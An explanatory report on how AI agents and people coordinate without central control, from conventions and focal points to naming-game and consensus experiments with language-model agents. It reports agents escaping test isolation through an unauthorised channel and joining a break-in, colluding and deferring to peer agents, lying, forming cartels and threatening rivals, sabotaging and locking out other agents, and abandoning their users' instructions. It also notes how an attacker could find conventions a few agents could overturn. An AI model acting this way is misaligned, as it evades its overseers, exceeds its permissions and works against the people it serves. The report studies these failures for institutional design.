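# Coordination among many AI agents and people without central control

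## What does it mean to coordinate when no one is in charge?

People coordinate when they make separate choices that each work given the others. Two friends coordinate when they turn up at the same restaurant, and millions of drivers coordinate when they all keep to the right. Sometimes a person with authority tells everyone what to do, but much coordination happens without instructions. People understand one another even though no office decided what most English words mean, and a city's shops mostly have bread even though no official tells the bakeries how many loaves to bake. Philosophers and economists have tried to explain this kind of order since at least the eighteenth century, when David Hume gave the example of two men who row a boat in time with each other though neither has promised anything. Companies and individuals now also hand tasks to AI systems that trade, negotiate and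 share work with other software, often with no one in charge of them all.

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, messages or payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. The principal and operator are sometimes the same, but when a traveller asks a travel company's booking agent to find a flight, the traveller is the principal and the company is the operator.

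Under central control, one party can direct every participant and settle every dispute, as a head chef does in a restaurant kitchen. An arrangement is decentralised when no party has that power, though it may still have shared rules and local leaders. One example is a crowd crossing a station concourse at rush hour. A polycentric arrangement is a decentralised one with several centres of authority that make decisions independently. Many large urban areas are polycentric, with town councils, school boards and water districts that each manage their own affairs.

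### Two small games

Suppose two agents with different principals each prepare half of a dataset and cannot exchange messages beforehand. Each must save its half in format A or format B. Either format works, but the halves can be combined only if the formats match. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff, and the second is the other agent's.

| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
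|---|---|---|
| First agent picks A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium when no participant could do better by changing only its own choice. Here, both agents choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, because an agent that switches alone reduces its payoff from 1 to 0.

Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they both pick A or both pick B, and 0 otherwise. If the first agent thinks the second will pick A with probability p, it expects to earn p from A and 1 − p from B, so it should pick A whenever p is above one half. But the second agent's choice depends in turn on its guess about the first. David Lewis traced this regress through several layers, with each agent working out what the other expects it to expect, in *Convention* (1969), the book that set the terms for most later philosophy on the subject.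 The regress does no harm if the agents get an expectation from some outside source, but it can't produce one, because the options are symmetrical and any argument for A becomes an equally good argument for B when the labels are swapped. Under the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory, the most ambitious attempt to select equilibria by reasoning alone, both players of such a game choose at random (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). Two agents that toss coins match half the time and earn 1/2 on average, whereas they would earn 1 if both always picked A or both always picked B.

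Coordination also depends on the stakes. In one of Lewis's variants, two participants each gain 3 if both choose the first option, but one who chooses it alone loses 26. If both choose the second option, each gains 1, and one who chooses it alone gets nothing. A participant needs to be more than 90 per cent confident that the other will choose the first option before it is worth trying, even though matching on it is better for both. The problem gets worse with more participants. Lewis imagined a millionaire who offers to divide a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends $10, and remarked that he himself would keep his $10.

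The prisoner's dilemma is a different kind of problem, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion. Police question two prisoners separately, and each can confess or stay silent. The table below shows Lewis's payoffs, which one can read as years in prison with a minus sign.

| | Second confesses | Second stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First confesses | −8, −8 | −1, −10 |
| First stays silent | −10, −1 | −2, −2 |

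The first prisoner does better by confessing whatever the second does, getting −8 rather than −10 if the second confesses and −1 rather than −2 if the second stays silent. The second faces the same comparison, so both confess and get −8 each. This is the only equilibrium, and it is stable, even though each would get −2 if both stayed silent.

Lewis marked the difference with the idea of a coordination equilibrium, in which no participant would be better off if any one of them, themselves included, had acted differently. Two agents using the same format are in such an equilibrium, but two prisoners who both confess are not, since each would have gained if the other had kept quiet. In the format game an announcement is enough, because once the first agent says "A", the second wants A too, and neither gains by going back on it. The prisoners could promise each other silence, but each would still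 do better by confessing, so they need something further, such as a penalty or a future together. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued that a rule of reciprocity can become established among people who meet repeatedly. Under this rule, each person cooperates while the other does, punishes a defection for a fixed number of rounds, and then forgives.

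Many real cases lie between these two. If format A suits the first agent's tools and B the second's, a match on A might be worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, a match on B the reverse, and a mismatch nothing to either. If they choose randomly and independently, the equilibrium is for each to pick its own favourite two times in three. They then match only four times in nine and average 2/3 each. If both can see the same coin toss and follow it, they always match and average 3/2 each. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light does the same job at a crossing, where drivers need a signal they can all see but no authority over one another.

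### Habits and landmarks

Reasoning does not pick the equilibrium, so Lewis proposed that convention does. A convention is a way of acting that people follow because they expect each other to, even though another way would have worked. His full definition applies to a situation that recurs in a population. Everyone conforms to a regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Everyone also prefers that the last hold-out conform once all the others do. Some alternative regularity must have been able to work in the same way, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is an example. A driver keeps right because they expect oncoming drivers to do so, wants them to do so, and would just as happily keep left in a country where people keep left.

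A convention can start by explicit agreement or by luck, with no meeting or decree, because whatever worked last time then serves as a precedent. But people can read the same precedent in different ways. Suppose I phoned you yesterday, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you phone me and the line drops again. We could follow yesterday's precedent by having me ring back, since I did so yesterday, or by having you ring back, since the original caller did. Lewis thought that precedents work only because people happen to notice the same similarities and ignore the countless others. Sugden later used this to object to theories in which participants simply learn a convention from experience, because they can learn the same lesson from the same history only if they already agree on what counts as a repeat.

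*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but the philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions tell people what they ought to do. A circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes that hardly anyone follows, and those who don't send them still feel reproached. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against the preferences of others as well as their own. Gilbert replied that this tendency is not part of what a convention is. If Gilbert is right about people, fear of disapproval helps keep human conventions in place, and it is an open question how much of that carries over to agents.

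In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people coordinate the first time, when they have no precedent to follow. He asked how a couple who lose each other in a department store manage to meet. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. Such a choice is now called a focal point. Schelling tried similar puzzles on a sample he admitted was unscientific. When asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them picked at random would match about three times in four. When told to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place or hour given, more than half chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon.

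Focal points are arbitrary, and they can be unfair. In one version of a puzzle about two parachutists who must find each other, only one knew where the other had landed. Nearly all the respondents in that position accepted that they would have to do all the walking. What stands out also depends on the person. Schelling explained in a 2005 interview, Steelman's *Thomas Schelling*, that many of the first people he asked where to meet in New York were Yale students, who met their dates under the clock at Grand Central because every train from their colleges went there. Later students almost never chose it. What stands out may also differ between people and machines. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than 20 AI models with people on games of this type, and warns that their joint work may fail when messages are scarce and different things stand out to each.

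### What a centre cannot know

When a group must choose between formats A and B and either will do, it is often sensible to appoint someone to choose. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against handling every decision this way. He was writing about whether one authority could plan an economy. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought they would lack knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle on Thursdays or which ship is leaving half empty. The person who knows such a fact can use it only if the decision is left to them or made with their active help.

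A central office can't just collect these facts, for two reasons. First, it works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Second, circumstances keep changing, and Hayek held that economic problems arise only because of change. A board that gathers all the knowledge before issuing orders will be late, so someone on the spot has to decide.

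People who make their own decisions still need to know something about everyone else, and Hayek argued that they can learn it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or a new use for tin appears. The price of tin rises, so people who use it economise or switch to substitutes, which pushes up the price of the substitutes too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, and hardly any of them need to know which of the two events caused the change.

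The standard reply to Hayek is that some decisions need one view of the whole. A price reflects only what buyers and sellers take into account, so it leaves out the smoke that drifts over a neighbour's washing. Even Econlib's *Information and Prices*, which favours markets, accepts that wise regulation, taxes or subsidies can, at least in theory, remedy such side effects. Other cases do not involve prices. If ten landowners each choose the height of their own stretch of flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest. Hayek's argument shows what a centre gives up by making such decisions. That is a reason to centralise them one at a time, but it does not show that they should stay local.

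AI may shift the balance toward central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case because it lets companies record and own unwritten local know-how, and lets headquarters process far more of it. The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and finds the early evidence largely consistent with this. An assessment on the economics site VoxEU disagrees, arguing that Hayek's critique applies more strongly now because it has become clearer how hard it is to combine scattered information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument seems strong for facts, such as which machine is idle. It is weaker for the other thing Hayek thought only individuals know, which is how much their different goals matter to them. For example, recording everything a warehouse manager knows does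 not reveal what the customers would rather go without.

### How agents differ from the people institutions were made for

An institution is a lasting set of rules about who may do what, who checks, and what happens when someone breaks the rules. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opens by observing that people designed today's institutions for people, assuming that oversight at human speed is enough. Anthropic adds that interactions between agents could outnumber all others before anyone understands what makes them go well.

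*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how AI agents undermine the assumptions behind existing institutions. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring and sanctions, all of which depend on members keeping the same identity over time. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name. Expulsion from a fishing cooperative may ruin a fisherman, but an operator whose agent is expelled may only have to restart it. Agents' speed removes another safeguard. Writing a scientific paper used to take months, which kept the number of papers low enough for reviewers to handle, but agents can produce manuscripts faster than any pool of volunteers can review them.

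Many agents run on the same underlying model and share its errors, so, as Törnberg notes, agreement among them may be weak evidence that they are right. They can also make the same choices. In one trial, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment to build a game together, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name.

In the games above, such agents should find it easy to match but hard to act differently when the situation calls for it, as it does for Lewis's campers, who must each search for firewood in a different direction. Similarity also doesn't guarantee cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each near-copy can expect the other to choose as it does. When Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly and could exchange messages, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which cut their total reward. The company expects agents outside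 the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and makers, though still less than people would.

Most agents also lack a lasting reputation. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) picture a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the catch. Among people, fines and damaged reputations make the ninety less likely to copy the ten next time. They argue that agents will interact without fines, reputations or a central authority. Törnberg would therefore hold the people and organisations that run the agents accountable, and would keep records of what each agent did and which model it used. Operators outlast their agents, so others can remember them and exclude them if necessary.

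None of these differences prevents agents from coordinating. According to Törnberg, in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used it to divide up tasks and develop their own conventions. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

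## How do coordination, obedience, consensus and surveillance differ?

Suppose thirty vehicles deliver to a market every weekday. People drive eighteen and AI agents drive twelve, on behalf of nine companies. The loading dock has three bays, and each vehicle takes fifteen minutes to unload. If all the vehicles arrive at seven, the last three wait two and a quarter hours and the average wait is over an hour. If three arrive every fifteen minutes, none of them has to wait.

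The drivers might arrive in threes because a dispatcher orders it, because all thirty have agreed to it, because cameras and fines pressure them into it, or because each has a usual time and expects the others to keep to theirs. Someone watching at the gate could tell these cases apart only when something changed.

Coordination means that the drivers' separate choices fit together. Obedience, consensus and surveillance are ways of getting that fit, but a group can have any of them and still be uncoordinated. Thirty drivers can obey a dispatcher who sends them all to bay 2. They can agree unanimously that the queue is unacceptable and still all come at seven. They can also jam the gate while a camera is watching them.

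Coordination, obedience, consensus and surveillance each have a rough test. For coordination, the test is whether a driver's own best choice changes when the others change what they do. A baker who comes at 8:15 because the bread is ready then, whatever anyone else does, is not coordinating. For obedience, the test is whether the pattern survives without the person giving orders. For consensus, it is whether a member who disagrees can still take part. For surveillance, it is whether conduct changes when the observation stops.

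Removing an authority to see whether people change their behavior can mislead as a test for obedience. In 1967 the Swedish government ordered all traffic to move from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning. Drivers obeyed, but keeping right soon became a convention, and they would hardly drift back to the left if the government disappeared. The test can also suggest obedience where there is none. If the person who chalks up the arrival times falls ill, the drivers who use her list may bunch up again, even though they never obeyed her. A safer test is to keep the person, change what she asks for, and see whether the drivers comply.

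### Reasons that do not depend on content

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer builds on H. L. A. Hart's observation that a commander may order many acts that have nothing in common, and intends the order to be a reason for doing each of them regardless of what the act is. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. Gur (2011), in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, quotes Raz's example of an authority who may command him to leave the room or to stay in it, and whose command gives him a reason either way.

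Gur separates a strong and a weak version of the idea. In the strong version, the fact that someone in authority said so is itself a reason. In the weak version, there is a good reason to let a person or body decide, and that reason holds across many possible decisions. Raz gives the example of a chess club whose committee limits members to three guests. The rule binds members because it is good for the committee to run the club's affairs, whatever the merits of that limit. The weak version is much easier to accept. It also covers driving on the right, since people would have just as good a reason to keep left if the law required that.

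Obedience and convention are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behavior. One driver keeps right because the law demands it, and another because the law is a good guide to what oncoming drivers will do. If the government made a pointless rule, such as requiring drivers to sound the horn at every lamp post, only the first driver would follow it.

Raz also held that an order replaces some of a person's other reasons, whereas advice is only weighed against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a manager whose instruction settles what an employee should do, even if the employee knows a more efficient way. The instruction may not settle it if the task is dangerous or immoral, because reasons of safety and morality can lie outside the manager's authority.

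The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought no one should ever accept such an arrangement, because everyone has a duty to act on their own moral judgement. Raz replied that authority is normally justified by helping people act on reasons they already have. The drivers at the market already want to unload quickly and keep out of one another's way, but none of them can see all thirty itineraries. If a dispatcher can, each driver does better by following her than by guessing. Raz considered the ability to secure coordination a major ground of political authority, possibly the main one.

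Raz's defence justifies less authority than most rulers claim, because it covers only people who would do worse by deciding for themselves, and only the matters on which they would do worse. He also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, government psychologists should not choose a person's friends, even if they might choose better than that person would.

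Critics have asked how it can be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. A driver with thawing fish has to consider whether this is an exception to the dispatcher's order, and so is deliberating again. Raz answered that people should watch only for clear exceptions. Stephen Darwall's objection seems to me harder to answer. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but does not owe the adviser obedience. Thomas Christiano gave the example of an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he will run it worse than anyone else would. Following their orders serves his own good reasons, yet it would be perverse to say they have authority over him. One repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Nathan Adams, adds that whoever gives the orders must be trustworthy and accept responsibility for giving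 them.

### Agreement about what?

"Consensus" can mean agreement in belief, in values or on a shared record. The drivers agree in belief if they all think that unloading takes fifteen minutes. They agree in values if they all think that fresh fish should go ahead of furniture. They agree on a record if they all read the same board, which shows that van 12 has bay 3 at 8:15. The fishmonger and the furniture shop can disagree about priorities and still use the board. Computer scientists have methods for keeping such a record the same for everyone even when some members are faulty.

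A convention needs less agreement than a unanimous plan. The drivers must expect the same behaviour from one another and must all want a free bay when they arrive, but they do not have to think the arrangement is the best one or agree about whose goods matter most.

Sharing a belief can also do harm. Törnberg distinguishes cooperating well from judging well, and cites formal models in which more communication makes a group agree too early. If all thirty drivers wrongly believe that unloading takes ten minutes, they can unanimously adopt a timetable in which the tenth vehicle at each bay waits 45 minutes.

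Groups often count silence as agreement. When the chair of a board proposes a meeting date and asks for objections, members who say nothing have arguably consented. The philosopher A. John Simmons thought this holds only if everyone understands silence that way, knows when and how to respond, and can object without suffering too much for it. In Lea Brilmayer's variation, a window washer makes the same proposal. The members' silence then does not commit them to the date, because the window washer has no standing to propose one. A delivery agent that writes "all vans to bay 2 unless anyone objects" is in much the same position, unless the drivers have given it the job of making such proposals. The deadline for objections also matters, because eleven other agents may reply within two seconds, before a person at the wheel has seen the message.

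### Watching and being watched

Conventions depend on observation because people learn them by seeing what others do. Surveillance is observation by a party that the people being watched cannot observe or hold to account in return. A camera that feeds a locked office is surveillance, but a log of arrivals is not if every company can read it, dispute it and use it to check the market's own vans.

Drivers may behave differently when a camera is switched off, but they may also do so when a log that their equals can read is closed, because people also behave better when their equals can see them. Telling surveillance from monitoring among equals therefore also requires checking whether the people being watched can watch the watchers. In the fishing and farming communities that Ostrom studied, members often monitored one another and penalized rule-breaking lightly at first.

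An observer at a distance also needs the world to be simple. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments standardised surnames, measures and land records so that officials could understand the society they governed. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. The count had been a reasonable guide to a house's size, but the tax led householders to build with fewer openings. Scott thought the dark, airless rooms harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

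### Four ways to run the dock

A dispatcher needs all nine companies to accept her, and she needs facts that only the drivers have, such as which load is thawing. She has to be paid a salary, and she causes some delay because every change has to pass through her. She is most useful when something breaks. If a pipe bursts over bay 2 at 7:40, she can redirect everyone with a single call, and this is the sort of case Raz had in mind. But if she makes a mistake or someone impersonates her, thirty vehicles follow the wrong instructions at once.

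Consensus requires all thirty drivers to accept the same plan. If each driver independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given plan, the chance that all thirty accept it is 0.95 to the thirtieth power, or about 21 per cent. The drawback is mainly the time it takes to agree, and the drivers have to agree again whenever a new vehicle joins. The benefit is that nobody has to follow a plan they rejected. Consensus fails when one driver holds out, who may sincerely object or may want the seven o'clock slot in exchange for agreeing.

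Cameras and fines need number plates, someone to set the penalty and the power to collect it. They cost money, cause disputes and reduce the drivers' privacy. A fine for staying longer than fifteen minutes can clear a bay, but it gives the drivers no way to decide who should come when, so all thirty can still turn up at seven without breaking a rule. Some will overstay and risk the fine. If the fine is £40 and the market catches one offender in four, overstaying costs £10 on average, so a driver who gains £12 by it is still £2 better off. Others will leave after fourteen minutes with half the load still on board and rejoin the queue.

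Posted slots need a board listing ten start times for each bay, and drivers who give way to whoever holds the slot. Each vehicle takes a free slot and keeps it. A driver who arrives early finds the bays full, so keeping to the slot is the best choice as long as the others do the same. This is a convention, because another allocation would have worked equally well. It takes little to set up but works badly when something unexpected happens. If the first vehicle at a bay overruns by fifteen minutes, the nine behind it each wait fifteen minutes. An empty slot in the middle of the morning would absorb the delay for the vehicles after it. The board also favours whoever comes first, and one company's agents could book every early slot before a person has found the board. The drivers then need a limit of one slot per vehicle and someone to check that it is followed.

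The table applies the tests to each arrangement.

| | The person in charge leaves | One driver dislikes the plan | Observation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's orders | Drivers bunch up again unless the times have become a habit | The driver can unload by following orders anyway | Little changes if drivers accept her authority |
| Unanimous plan | The plan stands | There is no plan until the driver gives way | The plan holds as long as drivers keep their word |
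| Cameras and fines | Fines lapse when nobody collects them | The driver complies or pays | Overstaying returns |
| Posted slots | Drivers carry on if someone keeps up the board | The driver can grumble and use a slot | Drivers carry on if they can still see the board and the bays |

Real docks mix these arrangements, and a sensible market might use posted slots on ordinary days and a dispatcher when a pipe bursts. Having none of them can be worse for agents than for people. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other means of coordinating, they sent it requests as often as thirty times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The company suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's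 tendency to collaborate.

### When an agent takes a message for an order

Hart (1997), in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, explains how commands differ from other ways of getting someone to act. Someone who gives a command wants the listener to act at least partly because the listener recognises that intention. Shouting "boo" makes a person jump without their recognising any intention. A neighbour who is told that their house is on fire goes home because of the fire, not because they recognise that the speaker wants them to.

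Agents have difficulty telling information from orders, since "bay 2 has flooded" and "go to bay 3" both reach them as text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that each had an owner but also dealt with other people and agents. It found that they lacked a coherent picture of whom they served and what they owed to everyone else. The underlying models process instructions and data in the same way, so the paper concludes that they cannot reliably authenticate an instruction. That seems right about the models themselves, though the software around them can still check who sent a message before treating it as an order.

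It would help to distinguish kinds of influence. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) separates observing another agent's decision, recommending an action that the other may refuse, and overriding the other's choice. In one example, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician can replace it with another. Without such distinctions, a chain of small requests can add up to a large change in what agents do. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) warns that requests passed between devices could gradually redirect their work to purposes that nobody authorised. It would let agents coordinate freely within what their user has approved, but require them to check with the user before committing to anything further. A delivery agent could then swap an 8:15 slot for an 8:30 one by itself, but would have to ask before agreeing to carry another company's pallets.

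Appointing a boss does not guarantee coordination. In one version of its game-building trials, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

### Deference learned in training

Some of the confusion may arise because developers train agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task and hands out the parts. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that this training can teach agents to defer to other agents much more widely. An agent that readily drops its own task for one that a group assigns is easy to draw into large-scale collusion. In Raz's terms, the orchestrator has some claim to obedience because the operator put it in charge, but a crowd of other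 agents has none.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes of the July 2026 break-in by its agents, including that the agents adopted goals from one another. It attributes their unprompted communication to training in which agents work together. Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks subagent training played an important role in the agents' deference. These are a developer's beliefs about its own models, not results from comparing models with and without the training. Anderson acknowledges that the agents may have been easy to influence because the group justified what they were already inclined to do. He would find deference less worrying if it came largely from subagent training than if agents had learned it as a generally useful way to get results.

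OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but Anderson warns that efforts to curb collusion, conflict and poor coordination can undermine one another. An agent that resists pressure from others may stick to its own task so firmly that people struggle to correct it. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions gives them a reason to hide their work and claim credit for other agents' work. In a simulated contest between vending businesses, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic blamed training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which was trained without either. This is the best evidence so far about deference, because Anthropic changed the training and the behaviour changed.

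Making every agent obey its own operator would not be enough either. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each of its members accepts it.

Obedience to different principals can cause conflict. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model it tested began sabotaging its rivals. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs still ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs the agents settled the conflict with a contest over whose version performed best, and the losers handed over the program, abandoning their own users' instructions.

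## Can large groups settle on a shared convention by themselves?

The drivers at the loading dock could coordinate their arrivals because they all read the same board, but many conventions form without a shared board. Baronchelli (2018), in *The emergence of consensus*, gives the example of the word "spam" for unwanted email, which most people who use it picked up from a few others without discussing it. He calls such agreement spontaneous when no central institution takes part and people try only to coordinate with whoever they are dealing with at the time.

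### The naming game

Much of the research on spontaneous agreement uses a model called the naming game. Each player starts with an empty list of names for the same object. At every step, two players meet at random, and one says a name picked at random from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both players delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it.

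Suppose Ana makes up the name "blick" and says it to Ben, who writes it down. Carla then makes up "dax" and says it to Ben, who now has both names. When Ben next meets Ana, he happens to say "blick". She has it on her list, so they both keep only "blick", and only Carla still has "dax".

In a large group, many names are in use for a while, and then one becomes more common and replaces the rest. To see why, suppose there are only two names, A and B, and a player who knows only A meets one who knows both. Half the time the first player speaks and says A, and both players then keep only A. The other half of the time the second player speaks, and is equally likely to say A, with the same result, or B, which the first player then learns. So A gains in three quarters of these meetings and B in one quarter. B has the same advantage when a player who knows only B meets one who knows both, but if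 fewer players know only B, those meetings are rarer, so A's lead grows.

Copying alone would not have this effect. If players simply adopted the name used by whoever they met, a name with 30 supporters in a group of 100 would win 30 per cent of the time. In the naming game, a name with that share of a large group would almost always lose.

Players of the naming game can break the tie that stopped Lewis's reasoners, and they don't need to think about one another's expectations. One player happens to use a word first, as Ben did with "blick", and the rule for updating their lists turns that accident into a convention.

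### Agents in place of rules

In the classic naming game, a programmer decides how the players respond to one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models made those decisions. The groups usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five encounters and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no information that it belonged to a group.

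Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups running on Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting with others. This made A a focal point of the kind Schelling described. After the researchers removed A, individual agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference, but groups of them still settled on some letters more often than others.

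To find out where this bias came from, the researchers limited agents to two letters, Q and M. In their first encounter, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. After that, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not, and M's share in the second encounter was still near half, at 48.7 per cent. The bias appeared in the third encounter, when agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across the most likely histories, M's share rose to 56 per cent, and its lead grew in later encounters. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this bias.

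Critics objected that the models might just be repeating their training data, and that it was trivial for an agent to stick with a word that had worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the group bias and the tipping points found in the experiments. The reply seems right about the bias, since knowing how naming games usually go would not lead a model to favour M over Q. Its case is weaker for the agreement itself, which the scoring and the memory in the prompt make likely.

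### How few can overturn a convention

Once a group of these agents had agreed on a letter, they usually kept using it indefinitely. To test how stable this agreement was, the researchers filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter.

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a similar experiment with people. Ten groups first agreed on a name. The experimenters then added computer bots that kept using a different one and made up between 15 and 35 per cent of the group. The tipping point for switching to the new name was about 25 per cent. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language to 40 per cent for conventions about gender in company leadership.

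The threshold for agents also varied widely. With Llama 3, a committed minority of 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, was enough to overturn the weaker of the two letters. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took a majority of 67 per cent. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A single committed agent may therefore be able to overturn a convention that goes against a model's group bias, and an attacker could look for such conventions in advance by running the same model privately.

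### Following the majority

Ashery and colleagues' agents met in pairs, remembered their encounters and earned points. The agents in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) do none of these. Half start with opinion k and half with opinion z. A program picks one agent at a time and shows it a list of all the others, under random names, with the opinion each supports. It then asks the agent which opinion it wants to support. The prompt leaves out the agent's own previous opinion and any record of earlier turns, and offers no reward for agreeing.

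The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and gave each agent about ten turns. Groups of 50 agents became unanimous in all 20 trials when running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, but never when running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Let m be the group's average leaning. It is 1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. A split of 75 to 25 gives 0.5. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

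P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When β is 0, each agent picks either option with equal probability, and when β is very large, each agent sides with the majority however narrow it is. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, each of which tends to line up with the rest.

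The formula shows where a large group will end up. Count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1. An agent's expected choice is then P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(βm). The group stops drifting when the agents' expected new choices match the leaning the group already has:

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation, but it may not last. For small x, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a small leaning of m becomes roughly βm after everyone chooses again. The leaning shrinks back to an even split if β is below 1, and grows until the tanh curve flattens out if β is above 1. The table shows two large groups in which everyone chooses again at the same time.

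| Times everyone has chosen again | Leaning with β = 0.8 | Leaning with β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

With β = 0.8, even a 75 to 25 majority fades to an even split, because m = 0 is the only solution. With β = 1.5, a lead of 55 to 45 grows until m is about 0.86, with 93 per cent of the agents on one side. The equation also has a solution at m = −0.86, where the other side has the same majority. If the group starts evenly split, either side can win by chance.

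In a group of 50, the remaining 7 per cent is three or four dissenters. A β above 1 is enough for a lasting majority, but unanimity requires a higher β. Even in a unanimous group, an agent taking its turn picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at a time, which is fewer than one only if β is above half the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

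For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The largest group likely to become unanimous in a reasonable time was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one run, 150 Llama 3 agents disagreed and split into two camps, then kept splitting until the groups were small enough to stay together. These models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

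AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can maintain relationships without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because nobody gave people the same list of names and letters, and because a person who can maintain only 150 friendships could still count the votes of 1,000 strangers.

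### Is the limit about agreeing or about counting?

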